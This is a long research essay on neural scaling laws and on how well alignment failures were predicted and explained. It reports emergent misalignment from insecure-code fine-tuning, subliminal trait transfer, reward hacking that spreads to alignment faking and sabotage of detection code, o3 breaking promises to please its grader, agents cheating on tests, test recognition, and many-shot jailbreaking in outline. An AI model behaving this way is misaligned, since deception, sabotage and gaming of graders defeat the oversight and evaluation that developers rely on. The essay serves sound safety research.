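Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no "solid theoretical understanding" of any of their laws. They compared them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to its molecules, and hoped that somebody would find the equivalent of the molecular theory. They did work out that their laws must eventually fail, because the law for computation would at some point predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They estimated that the two would cross at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten.

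Simon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no framework yet robustly predicted the exponents in advance from the data and the architecture. They find this encouraging, since Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Boyle's law of gases were also regularities before anyone explained them. But until someone explains the exponents, developers can't know which changes would alter them. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) warns that the exponents may depend on how researchers prepare the data, and that the form of the curve may be an artefact of the fitting. The choice of form does affect the exponents. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for model size was 0.076 and Hoffmann and colleagues' was 0.34, largely because only Hoffmann's equation includes a floor, E.

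One proposed explanation concerns the dimension of the data, meaning the number of independent ways in which examples can vary. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, picture a network as covering a curved surface with flat tiles. On an ordinary two-dimensional surface, tiles half as wide fit the curve four times as closely, which cuts the squared error to a sixteenth, and covering the surface takes four times as many tiles. In d dimensions it takes 2^d times as many. If the number of tiles is proportional to the number of parameters, the exponent is

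α ≈ 4/d

Data that vary in more ways therefore need far more parameters for the same improvement. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this in small networks that learned to imitate other networks, where they could set the data's dimension. The theory fit language less well. An exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90 inside a GPT model. The theory only requires α to be at least 4/d, so this result doesn't refute it, but it isn't a successful prediction either. Because the theory describes how the loss approaches its floor, Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent may be the fairer comparison. That would imply only about 12 dimensions and make the mismatch worse.

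Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, start from skills instead. They suppose that predicting text requires a very long list of separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list or recalling a particular fact, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. Networks learn the most frequently useful skills first. If the kth skill is useful with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), the loss that remains above the floor after a network has learned n skills is proportional to

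1/n^α

A network with twice as many parameters has room for twice as many skills, so its loss follows a power law in size with the same exponent.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each one, a network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular digits was odd or even. Some subtasks came up much more often than others. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order from most to least frequent, and the average of these jumps was a smooth power law.

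Real language gave less clear results. On most tokens, the loss improved at several model sizes rather than one. Michaud and colleagues call these cases "polygenic", a term from genetics, because many skills would each have to contribute a little, but they concede that learning may simply be gradual. They also sorted a small model's correct predictions into clusters that might correspond to skills, and found that the frequency of the clusters fell with an exponent of about 1.24, while the theory predicted 1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so α could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.44, a range that includes both Kaplan and colleagues' value and Hoffmann and colleagues'.

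The theory makes a sharper prediction about data. Learning a rare skill takes a certain number of examples, so the exponent for data should be α/(1 + α), which is always smaller than the exponent for size. The published Chinchilla constants nearly fit, with a measured exponent of 0.28 and a predicted one of 0.25, but the corrected constants give 0.37 measured and 0.26 predicted. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls as training continues. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also objects that researchers can identify the supposed skills only after training, and that the theory treats them as independent although some build on others. The idea is still useful. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to explain why enlarging a model helps less when new text is scarce: rereading the same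 text doesn't add examples of rare skills.

### Deriving an exponent from language

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated exponents for data from two measurable properties of text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get further apart. At a distance of n tokens it is proportional to n^(−β). The second is how much easier the next token becomes to predict when more of the preceding text is known. With n earlier tokens, the remaining uncertainty above the floor is proportional to n^(−γ). (This β is not the one in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.)

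The argument then takes three steps. In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is proportional to 1/√P, so a network can detect a link between distant tokens only if the correlation is stronger than that. The greatest distance at which it can do so therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the network quickly learns to use everything within this distance, its loss above the floor is proportional to

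P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.325/1.76 ≈ 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94 give 0.141. Both values agreed with the exponents the team observed when training networks on increasing amounts of the same text, and they adjusted no constants to make the curves match.

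This comes closer to an explanatory theory than anything before it, since it specifies what would change the exponent (a text with different correlations) and where the reasoning should fail (in shallow networks, which can't learn quickly enough within the detectable distance). Cagnetta and colleagues still needed trained networks to estimate γ, although different kinds of network gave nearly the same value, so the exponent wasn't quite calculated from the text alone. Their tests were also small, with a detectable distance of a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models use contexts of over 100,000 tokens and train on trillions.

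*Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) offers a rival explanation, deriving an exponent of one-third from softmax, the step that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. When a network has to put nearly all the probability on a few options, its loss falls as a slow power law even if the data contain no power law. One-third lies between the published and corrected Chinchilla exponents for data, so those measurements can't rule it out. However, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) notes that exponents seem to depend more on the data than on the details of the architecture, which favours explanations like Cagnetta and colleagues'. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derive a similar curve for a much simpler model that predicts each token from the one before it. Several mechanisms can evidently produce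 a power law, so reproducing the curve is weak evidence for any of them.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Even a perfect theory of the loss would leave out much of what people want to know about a model. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that a smoothly falling loss might hide large changes in ability, just as smooth economic growth doesn't show the inventions behind it.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They called these abilities emergent and said nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

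Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps were a "mirage" created by the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model earns a point only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will get the whole answer right about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80 per cent accuracy per digit it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The score rises sharply while the underlying skill improves steadily, and anyone tracking accuracy per digit could have predicted the jump.

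This explains some cases but not all. Wei and colleagues had already shown three tasks on which the jump remained even with partial credit. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), objected to one of the smoother measures, the probability that a model gives to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. This probability can rise without the model getting better at telling right options from wrong ones. Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once the loss falls below a threshold, even with measures they considered suitable. They therefore proposed defining emergence by a model's loss rather than its size, but developers still have to find the threshold by experiment.

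The skill theory would account for both patterns. Performance should improve abruptly on a task that depends on one skill and gradually on a task that depends on many skills of different frequencies. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that measuring a language model's loss separately for different groups of examples reveals sudden improvements that are hidden in the average. This suggests that some abrupt changes are real, though it does not show that everything a model learns comes in separate pieces.

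### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

Some forecasts of ability have succeeded. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss using models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It also reported predicting GPT-4's success rate on a selection of programming problems, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of that compute.

Such successes may not be typical. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had tried to predict scores from the loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, scores jumped, fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated too much to be useful, or showed no trend.

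The trends also depended on details that seem unimportant. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a conversational question-answering test. RedPajama looked better for training when they measured the loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell irregularly in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. The two setups differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

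The second group's models had at most a billion parameters, so these results don't show how often forecasts fail for the largest models. In one case, a trend seemed to be missing only because the models' losses were too similar. Lourie and colleagues also think better methods may make forecasts more reliable, as they did for neural network training.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a more hopeful finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Models trained on the same data tend to have the same abilities if they reach the same pretraining loss, even if their size and architecture differ. This helps a developer who is planning a larger version of an existing model, but much less so if the developer changes the data or adds a long stage of reinforcement learning, which the original scaling laws did not cover.

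### Scaling laws for alignment

None of these forecasts concerns whether a model does what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton looked for a law that would help predict this. A reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use its scores to train other models. The reward model makes mistakes, and a model trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit them, so its score keeps rising while its answers get worse.

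To measure this cheaply, Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, and then selected answers that the small models scored highly. In the simplest method, a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks the best. The score from the large reward model followed the curve

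R = d(a − bd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the language model would normally write (it is the square root of a statistical distance called the KL divergence). The constant a is how quickly the answers improve at first, and b is how quickly exploitation cancels the gain. The true score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve, R = d(a − b log d).

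Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the small reward model, so researchers can estimate how much a larger one would help. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they extended the experiment to 60,000. In 2024, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found similar curves for methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. But a developer can't locate the peak without some true scores, which in ordinary use have to come from people. Developers also can't tell from the curve which mistakes the model will exploit.

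Other scaling laws concern misuse and supervision. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic filled long prompts with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. The models became more likely to comply as the number of examples grew, following a power law up to hundreds of examples. Further safety training increased the number of examples an attacker needed but did not make the curve less steep, so a long enough prompt would still succeed. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues used chess-style ratings to model how well weaker AI systems could supervise a stronger one. For a gap of 400 rating points, at which the stronger of two chess players should score about ten times as much as the weaker, they estimated that supervision would succeed 52 per cent of the time in a debate and between 9 and 14 per cent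 in three other games.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues tried to predict failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests. They estimated how likely a model was to respond harmfully to each query in a limited set, then used the highest of these probabilities to predict the worst case among up to 1,000 times as many queries. The forecasts assume that later queries will be of the same kind as those tested, and researchers must decide which behaviour to look for before they can estimate its probability.

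## Were the main alignment surprises foreseen, and are they explained?

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit safety organisation, came across a failure that nobody was looking for. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they were studying whether language models can describe their own habits. A model trained to prefer risky gambles called itself "risk-seeking", although its training data did not mention risk. They wanted to see whether the same would happen with a model trained on bad code.

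The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of data. The data paired 6,000 requests for code with answers that contained security flaws and no warning about them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the team asked it to rate its own alignment, it gave itself 40 out of 100, so they tried some harmless questions. It recommended muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who had had enough of her husband, and it wrote that AI should enslave humans.

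Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task of a different kind. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time. On a wider set of 48 preregistered questions, the figure was about 6 per cent. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports several controls that narrowed down the cause. A model trained on secure answers to the same requests stayed aligned. So did a model trained on the same insecure answers when the users in the data asked for insecure code for teaching. Another model learned to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request, and it was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so a test without the trigger would have missed the problem.

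The team also checked whether others would have predicted this. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising they would find each result on a list that mixed the real results with other possible ones. The researchers rated the real results "highly surprising", especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The nearest earlier idea was the "Waluigi effect", an informal conjecture from 2023 that training a chatbot to behave well also makes it easier to bring out an opposite character. That conjecture gave no reason to expect trouble from insecure code.

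### The persona explanation

A few months later, researchers at OpenAI proposed a mechanism in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They first showed that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. So did reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than thousands of written examples, so this result suggested that the model could already represent broad misalignment.

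They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. This second network splits the activity into separate features, in this case 2.1 million of them. They strengthened each of the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, and found that ten strongly influenced misalignment. In ordinary text, the most influential one was active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

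Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, including nasty ones. A nasty character is more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening it is an easy way to reduce the loss when training on bad advice. The character's other habits then appear on other subjects. This would also account for the teaching control, since writing insecure code for a class doesn't suggest a nasty character.

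The explanation led to new results beyond the original experiment. When 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data were bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the models still scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test. Harmful answers appeared once the bad share reached somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, the rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent, and training on correct health advice, an unrelated subject, lowered it to 0.5 per cent.

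Later experiments on other models mostly support the idea that the characters are there beforehand. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

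Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for the character before doing any harmful training. He gave a 14-billion-parameter model identical text twice, once describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and recorded the difference in its activity. This difference was largely the same across four unrelated subjects. He then fine-tuned the model on bad data while removing that part of its activity, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random part of the same size had no effect. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit, so it may have blocked learning from the bad data altogether, not just kept the habit from spreading. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the teaching control in this smaller model, where insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the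 time and the same code in a teaching context led to them 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time.

### Is there one kind of misalignment?

Anna Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different kinds of bad advice undergo similar internal changes. For each model, they averaged the difference in internal activity between misaligned and ordinary answers to get a direction, then compared the directions across models. The similarity was mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If this held generally, developers could watch for one warning sign of misalignment, whatever its cause.

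Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misalignment from different training data does not share a single direction. In one model, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. Removing the direction taken from an insecure-code model increased them to 15.3 per cent, so a developer who relied on it as a universal correction would have made the model worse.

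The same team proposed a simpler account, in which misalignment spreads to whatever resembles the training data. They used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test questions lay from the fine-tuning data. Questions closer to that data tended to get more harmful answers after training. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also predicted alignment scores from activity recorded before fine-tuning.

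This is the kind of advance prediction that an explanatory theory should provide, but it has limits. Li and colleagues averaged the questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the best-performing layer of each network, so predictions for single questions would be worse. For three of the four data sets, the nearest questions were also the most open-ended, and open-ended questions leave more room for a harmful answer. Li and colleagues argue that their pattern rules out a general evil persona, because models that were only told to be evil showed no such pattern on average. But one of the four models did show it, about as strongly as after fine-tuning. A persona might also be easier to bring out in some contexts than in others.

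Another possibility is that narrow training just wears away a model's safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests. But Wang and colleagues found nearly the same misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so this can't be the full explanation. *Position* (2026) also reports evidence that the training data need not be malicious. When models were trained on odd but harmless preferences, such as unpopular tastes in art and music, 54 of their 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) were misaligned, roughly the rate that other researchers have found with insecure code.

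Researchers can now detect emergent misalignment, cause it and reverse it, and they can partly predict which questions will bring it out. They still can't calculate how much misalignment a new fine-tuning dataset will cause.

### Traits that pass through numbers

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues, several of whom had worked on emergent misalignment, announced a stranger result, which they called subliminal learning, and published a partial explanation with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators, then fine-tune a second copy, the student, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student names cats more often than it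 did before fine-tuning when asked for its favourite animal. Misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

Nobody is known to have predicted this, and it defeats an obvious precaution, which is to read the training data and remove anything objectionable. But Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes it less mysterious. Suppose the teacher and the student start with the same weights, θ₀, and the teacher's weights move by a small amount d as it acquires the trait. For any input, the teacher's outputs then change by about Jd, where J is a table showing how much each output responds to each weight. The student has not moved yet, so Jd is also the gap between its outputs and the teacher's. If the student learns by reducing the square of that gap, its first step is

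Δ = ηJᵀJd

where η is the learning rate. To see whether this takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own movement:

d·Δ = η|Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher, whatever inputs the researchers choose. If the teacher acquired its trait through a step that lowered some loss, the student's step will also lower that loss or leave it unchanged.

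An example with two weights shows why the proof needs a shared starting point. Suppose the output is three times the first weight plus the second, and the teacher raises the first weight by 1 and lowers the second by 1, so its output rises by 2. To match that output, a student with the same starting weights moves them in proportion to 3 and 1, which gives steps of 6η and 2η, where η is the learning rate. The second weight moves the wrong way, but the student still moves towards the teacher overall, because multiplying each of its steps by the teacher's and adding the results gives 6η − 2η = 4η, which is positive. Now suppose another student started elsewhere, and its output responds to the two weights in the proportion 1 to 3. With the same gap to close, it takes steps of 2η and 6η, and the sum is 2η − 6η = −4η, so it moves towards the teacher's output but away from the teacher's trait.

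### How far the theorem reaches

The proof covers one small training step, but real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof does not guarantee that the student will keep moving towards a teacher that has moved far from the start. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student saw only images of random noise and learned to copy the teacher's three spare outputs, yet it then recognised 55 per cent of real digits on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

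Kitkana and Arora found that 78 per cent of the student's steps also helped with digits, but only very slightly. When they removed the helpful part of each step, the student's accuracy fell to 10 per cent, even though it copied the spare outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the theorem identifies the right mechanism, at least in a small network. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extended the algebra to explain why more spare outputs transfer more skill and why noise works better than real images, though experimenters had already observed both effects.

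For language models, the theorem does not indicate which traits will transfer or how strongly. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offered an answer in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that telling a model to love cats has roughly the same effect as adding one fixed set of numbers, a steering vector, to its internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. If so, a trait should transfer only if its vector can change the model's preferences directly. Across 16 animals, the vector's direct effect on preferences and the strength of transfer had a correlation of 0.75. There was no transfer for the four animals whose vectors had no direct effect, which included raccoons and frogs.

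Other parts of their account have not held up as well. They concluded that subliminal learning needs an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, but other teams have since produced it without one. Nief and colleagues called the whole effect an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and it usually faded when they changed the opening instructions between training and testing. For example, one student model trained to favour wolves mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers with the original instructions and in 13 per cent without those instructions.

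Four months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get the effect while training all the weights of a small model. They also corrected the more widespread belief that the teacher and student must share a starting point. Many people believed this because Cloud and colleagues had seen no transfer between models with different starting points, but the theorem proves only that a shared start is sufficient. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students and counted how many came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did.

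| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every control | Typical rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared history makes the effect far stronger, as the theorem suggests, but a little can pass without it. Part of the reason may simply be how often the teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues made up random sequences that copied only those frequencies, and these still passed on 40 to 92 per cent of the preference in the Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in the OLMo models. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every word instead of its written numbers, pairs that shared a starting point had no consistent advantage. A developer would have been wrong to treat the theorem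 as a safety rule and assume that a student built on a different model could not pick up the teacher's traits.

### From cheating on tests to wider misconduct

Conceptual arguments were a better guide to failures that come from reinforcement learning. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, for instance by making a program report that it has passed its tests when it has not. People had worried about this for years, but mostly as a nuisance within the task itself. The discovery of emergent misalignment gave them a reason to expect worse. In June 2025 Wang and colleagues warned that models which learn to give wrong answers for high reward "may generalize this narrowly misaligned behavior" to other situations. In their own early experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems scored 0 per cent on their main test of misalignment, but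 it was more prone to deception and to sabotaging oversight, and its toxic persona feature was more active.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a clearer case. They taught a model about ways to cheat, partly through invented documents. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks that they knew allowed cheating and that Anthropic had used to train real models. At about the time the model learned to cheat, it became worse on every measure of misalignment. It pretended to be aligned and cooperated with imaginary criminals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time.

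This matched the June warning fairly well, and the team tested an explanation. If a model becomes generally bad because it associates cheating with bad characters, cheating with permission should do less harm, just as insecure code did in a teaching context. During training, they told the model that exploiting the tests was acceptable. It kept cheating, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) caution in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this remedy is only partial and can still lead models to generalise in undesirable ways.

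### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied the more general possibility that a model learns to aim for whatever the grader (the program or model that scores its answers) will reward. This is another case of Brenner's inverse problem. Ordinary tests can't reveal the aim, because whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model behaves identically to one that aims to do what they intend.

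They solved this by fine-tuning one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts implying that the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy does what the grader supposedly rewards, the grader influences the model's behaviour more than the leadership does. They first checked the method on three models that had been separately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified which one each model had been trained to please.

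They then applied it to OpenAI's o3 at different points in a single run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete the task only by breaking the promise.

| Point in training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
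| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Preferences about programming style, which have nothing to do with honesty, showed a similar trend. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users or leadership, but their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. Deliberate training in reward hacking had a similar effect on another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, raising its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points. The o3 figures come from one training run, the trend varied from task to task, and OpenAI did not release these versions. The invented documents may also have had side effects. For example, reading about honesty seems to have made the early version more honest whatever the grader wanted.

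Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a trained model might pursue a goal of its own and behave well during training only to avoid being changed. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra argued that training on human feedback would push a capable model to do whatever earns high ratings, even when that differs from what people want. In 2023 Joe Carlsmith put the chance at about 25 per cent that a model trained by ordinary methods would scheme to gain power if it was capable enough to do so.

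Cotra came closest to predicting the o3 result, identifying both the cause (graders reward what looks good to them) and the direction of the effect. None of the three specified how much reinforcement learning would produce the behaviour, which kind of model would show it or how often. Højmark and colleagues' measurements cannot distinguish a model that seeks a high score for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, so they don't confirm the more alarming predictions of Hubinger and Carlsmith. Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to make models track the grader more, because that strategy works on many different tasks. Other developers can check this forecast on their own training runs.

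### The predictions side by side

| Finding | Foreseen? | By what reasoning? | Explained? | Explanation tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | No | None | Partly, by personas and by similarity to the training data | Yes, with some successes and some conflicting results |
| Subliminal learning | No | None | Yes for a first step from a shared start, partly for language models | Yes in small networks, with mixed results in language models |
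| Reward hacking leads to wider misconduct | Yes, in outline, months before | Comparison with emergent misalignment | Partly | Yes, by permitting the cheating |
| Siding with the grader | Yes, in outline, years before | Training rewards what graders approve of | Partly | Only by the trend within one training run |

These four rows can't give a reliable success rate, because a list of famous findings is a biased sample. Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning became famous because they were surprising, and fine-tuning experiments in which nothing odd happened rarely get written up. There is also a bias in the other direction, because people remember Cotra's argument, since something like it happened, and forget the many warnings that came to nothing. A fair test would need a large set of experiments, chosen before anyone knew the results, with predictions and reasons on record for each.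 Betley and colleagues' survey did a little of this by mixing real results with imaginary ones, but it measured how surprising researchers would find each result, not what explanation they had in mind.

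## Can testing alone show that a model is aligned?

When Højmark and colleagues tested the late version of o3, whether it kept a promise depended mostly on what it had read about the grader. A developer who ran only the test in which the grader supposedly rewarded honesty would have seen a fairly honest model. That result would have been accurate for that test, but a poor guide to how the model behaved once the grader's supposed preference changed.

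Developers test models for capability (what they can do) and for alignment (what they are disposed to do). Both kinds of test record how a model responds to certain inputs, but these records usually support firmer conclusions about capability than about alignment.

### What a good record is evidence of

One successful proof is enough to show that a model can prove a theorem, regardless of why it succeeded. But a claim that a model is aligned covers everything it would do, including in situations nobody has tried, so one good act is very weak evidence for it.

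There are several possible explanations for a model behaving well in every test. It may always do what its developers intend. It may aim for whatever the grader rewards, which so far has been good behaviour. It may behave well only in situations that resemble its safety training, or only when the input looks like a test. These explanations all predict the same test results but different future behaviour. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and it is why Brenner's inverse problem was so hard.

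Passing a test doesn't always prove capability either, because a model can pass by cheating. NIST, the American standards agency, has found agents passing tests with information they were not supposed to have. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity problems. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the time, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating, so the success rate without cheating was 26.1 per cent.

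Showing that a model lacks an ability is also very hard, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way. One serious failure can prove that a model is misaligned, just as one solution proves an ability. Betley and colleagues needed only a few harmless questions to find that something had gone wrong with the model they had trained on insecure code. Tests are therefore much better at showing that something can happen than that it never will. This is a bigger problem for alignment than for ability testing, because developers mostly want to know that certain things won't happen.

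### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a model goes through 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If it fails at a rate p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^3,000. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

If a model passes about 3,000 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 per cent. The true rate may be zero, but the tests can't rule out 0.1 per cent, which would mean about 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about 3 million tests without a failure.

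This bound depends on the tests being independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 30 prompts repeated 100 times each, and the model always behaves the same way on the same prompt. The testers then have only 30 independent cases, and the bound is 9.5 per cent.

The bound also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose 1 per cent of real uses are of a kind that no test included. The model might fail in all of them, so the bound for real use is 0.99 × 0.1 + 1 ≈ 1.1 per cent, about eleven times the original 0.1 per cent. More tests of the same kind cannot bring this bound below 1 per cent.

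Developers who test a model alone may leave its behaviour in teams untested. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. If the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of them cheated too. The effect persisted on a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, where the cheating rate was 70 per cent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent among agents that had seen nothing. An accurate measure of how often an agent cheats alone could therefore greatly underestimate how often it cheats in a team.

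### When a model can recognise a test

Tests are also unrepresentative if the model responds to them differently because they are tests. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Compare a reliable model, which always behaves well, with a "test-only" model, which behaves well only when it recognises a test. The rule is

odds after testing = odds before testing × P(record | reliable) / P(record | test-only)

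where P(record | reliable) is the chance that a reliable model would produce the record the testers saw. For a clean record, this is 1. If the test-only model recognises every test, its chance is also 1. The ratio is then 1, and the odds stay where they were however many tests the model passes.

Now suppose the test-only model recognises 90 per cent of tests and misbehaves in a tenth of the rest. It fails any given test with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so it passes 300 in a row with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. Passing all 300 shifts the odds in favour of the reliable model by a factor of 1/0.049, or about 20. Someone who began by thinking there was a 20 per cent chance that the model was test-only would now put that chance at about 1.2 per cent.

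| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that it passes 300 tests | Shift in the odds from 300 clean tests | Clean tests needed for a twentyfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.9% | 20 times | 300 |
| 99% | 74% | 1.35 times | 3,000 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 1.03 times | 30,000 |
| 100% | 100% | None | No number is enough |

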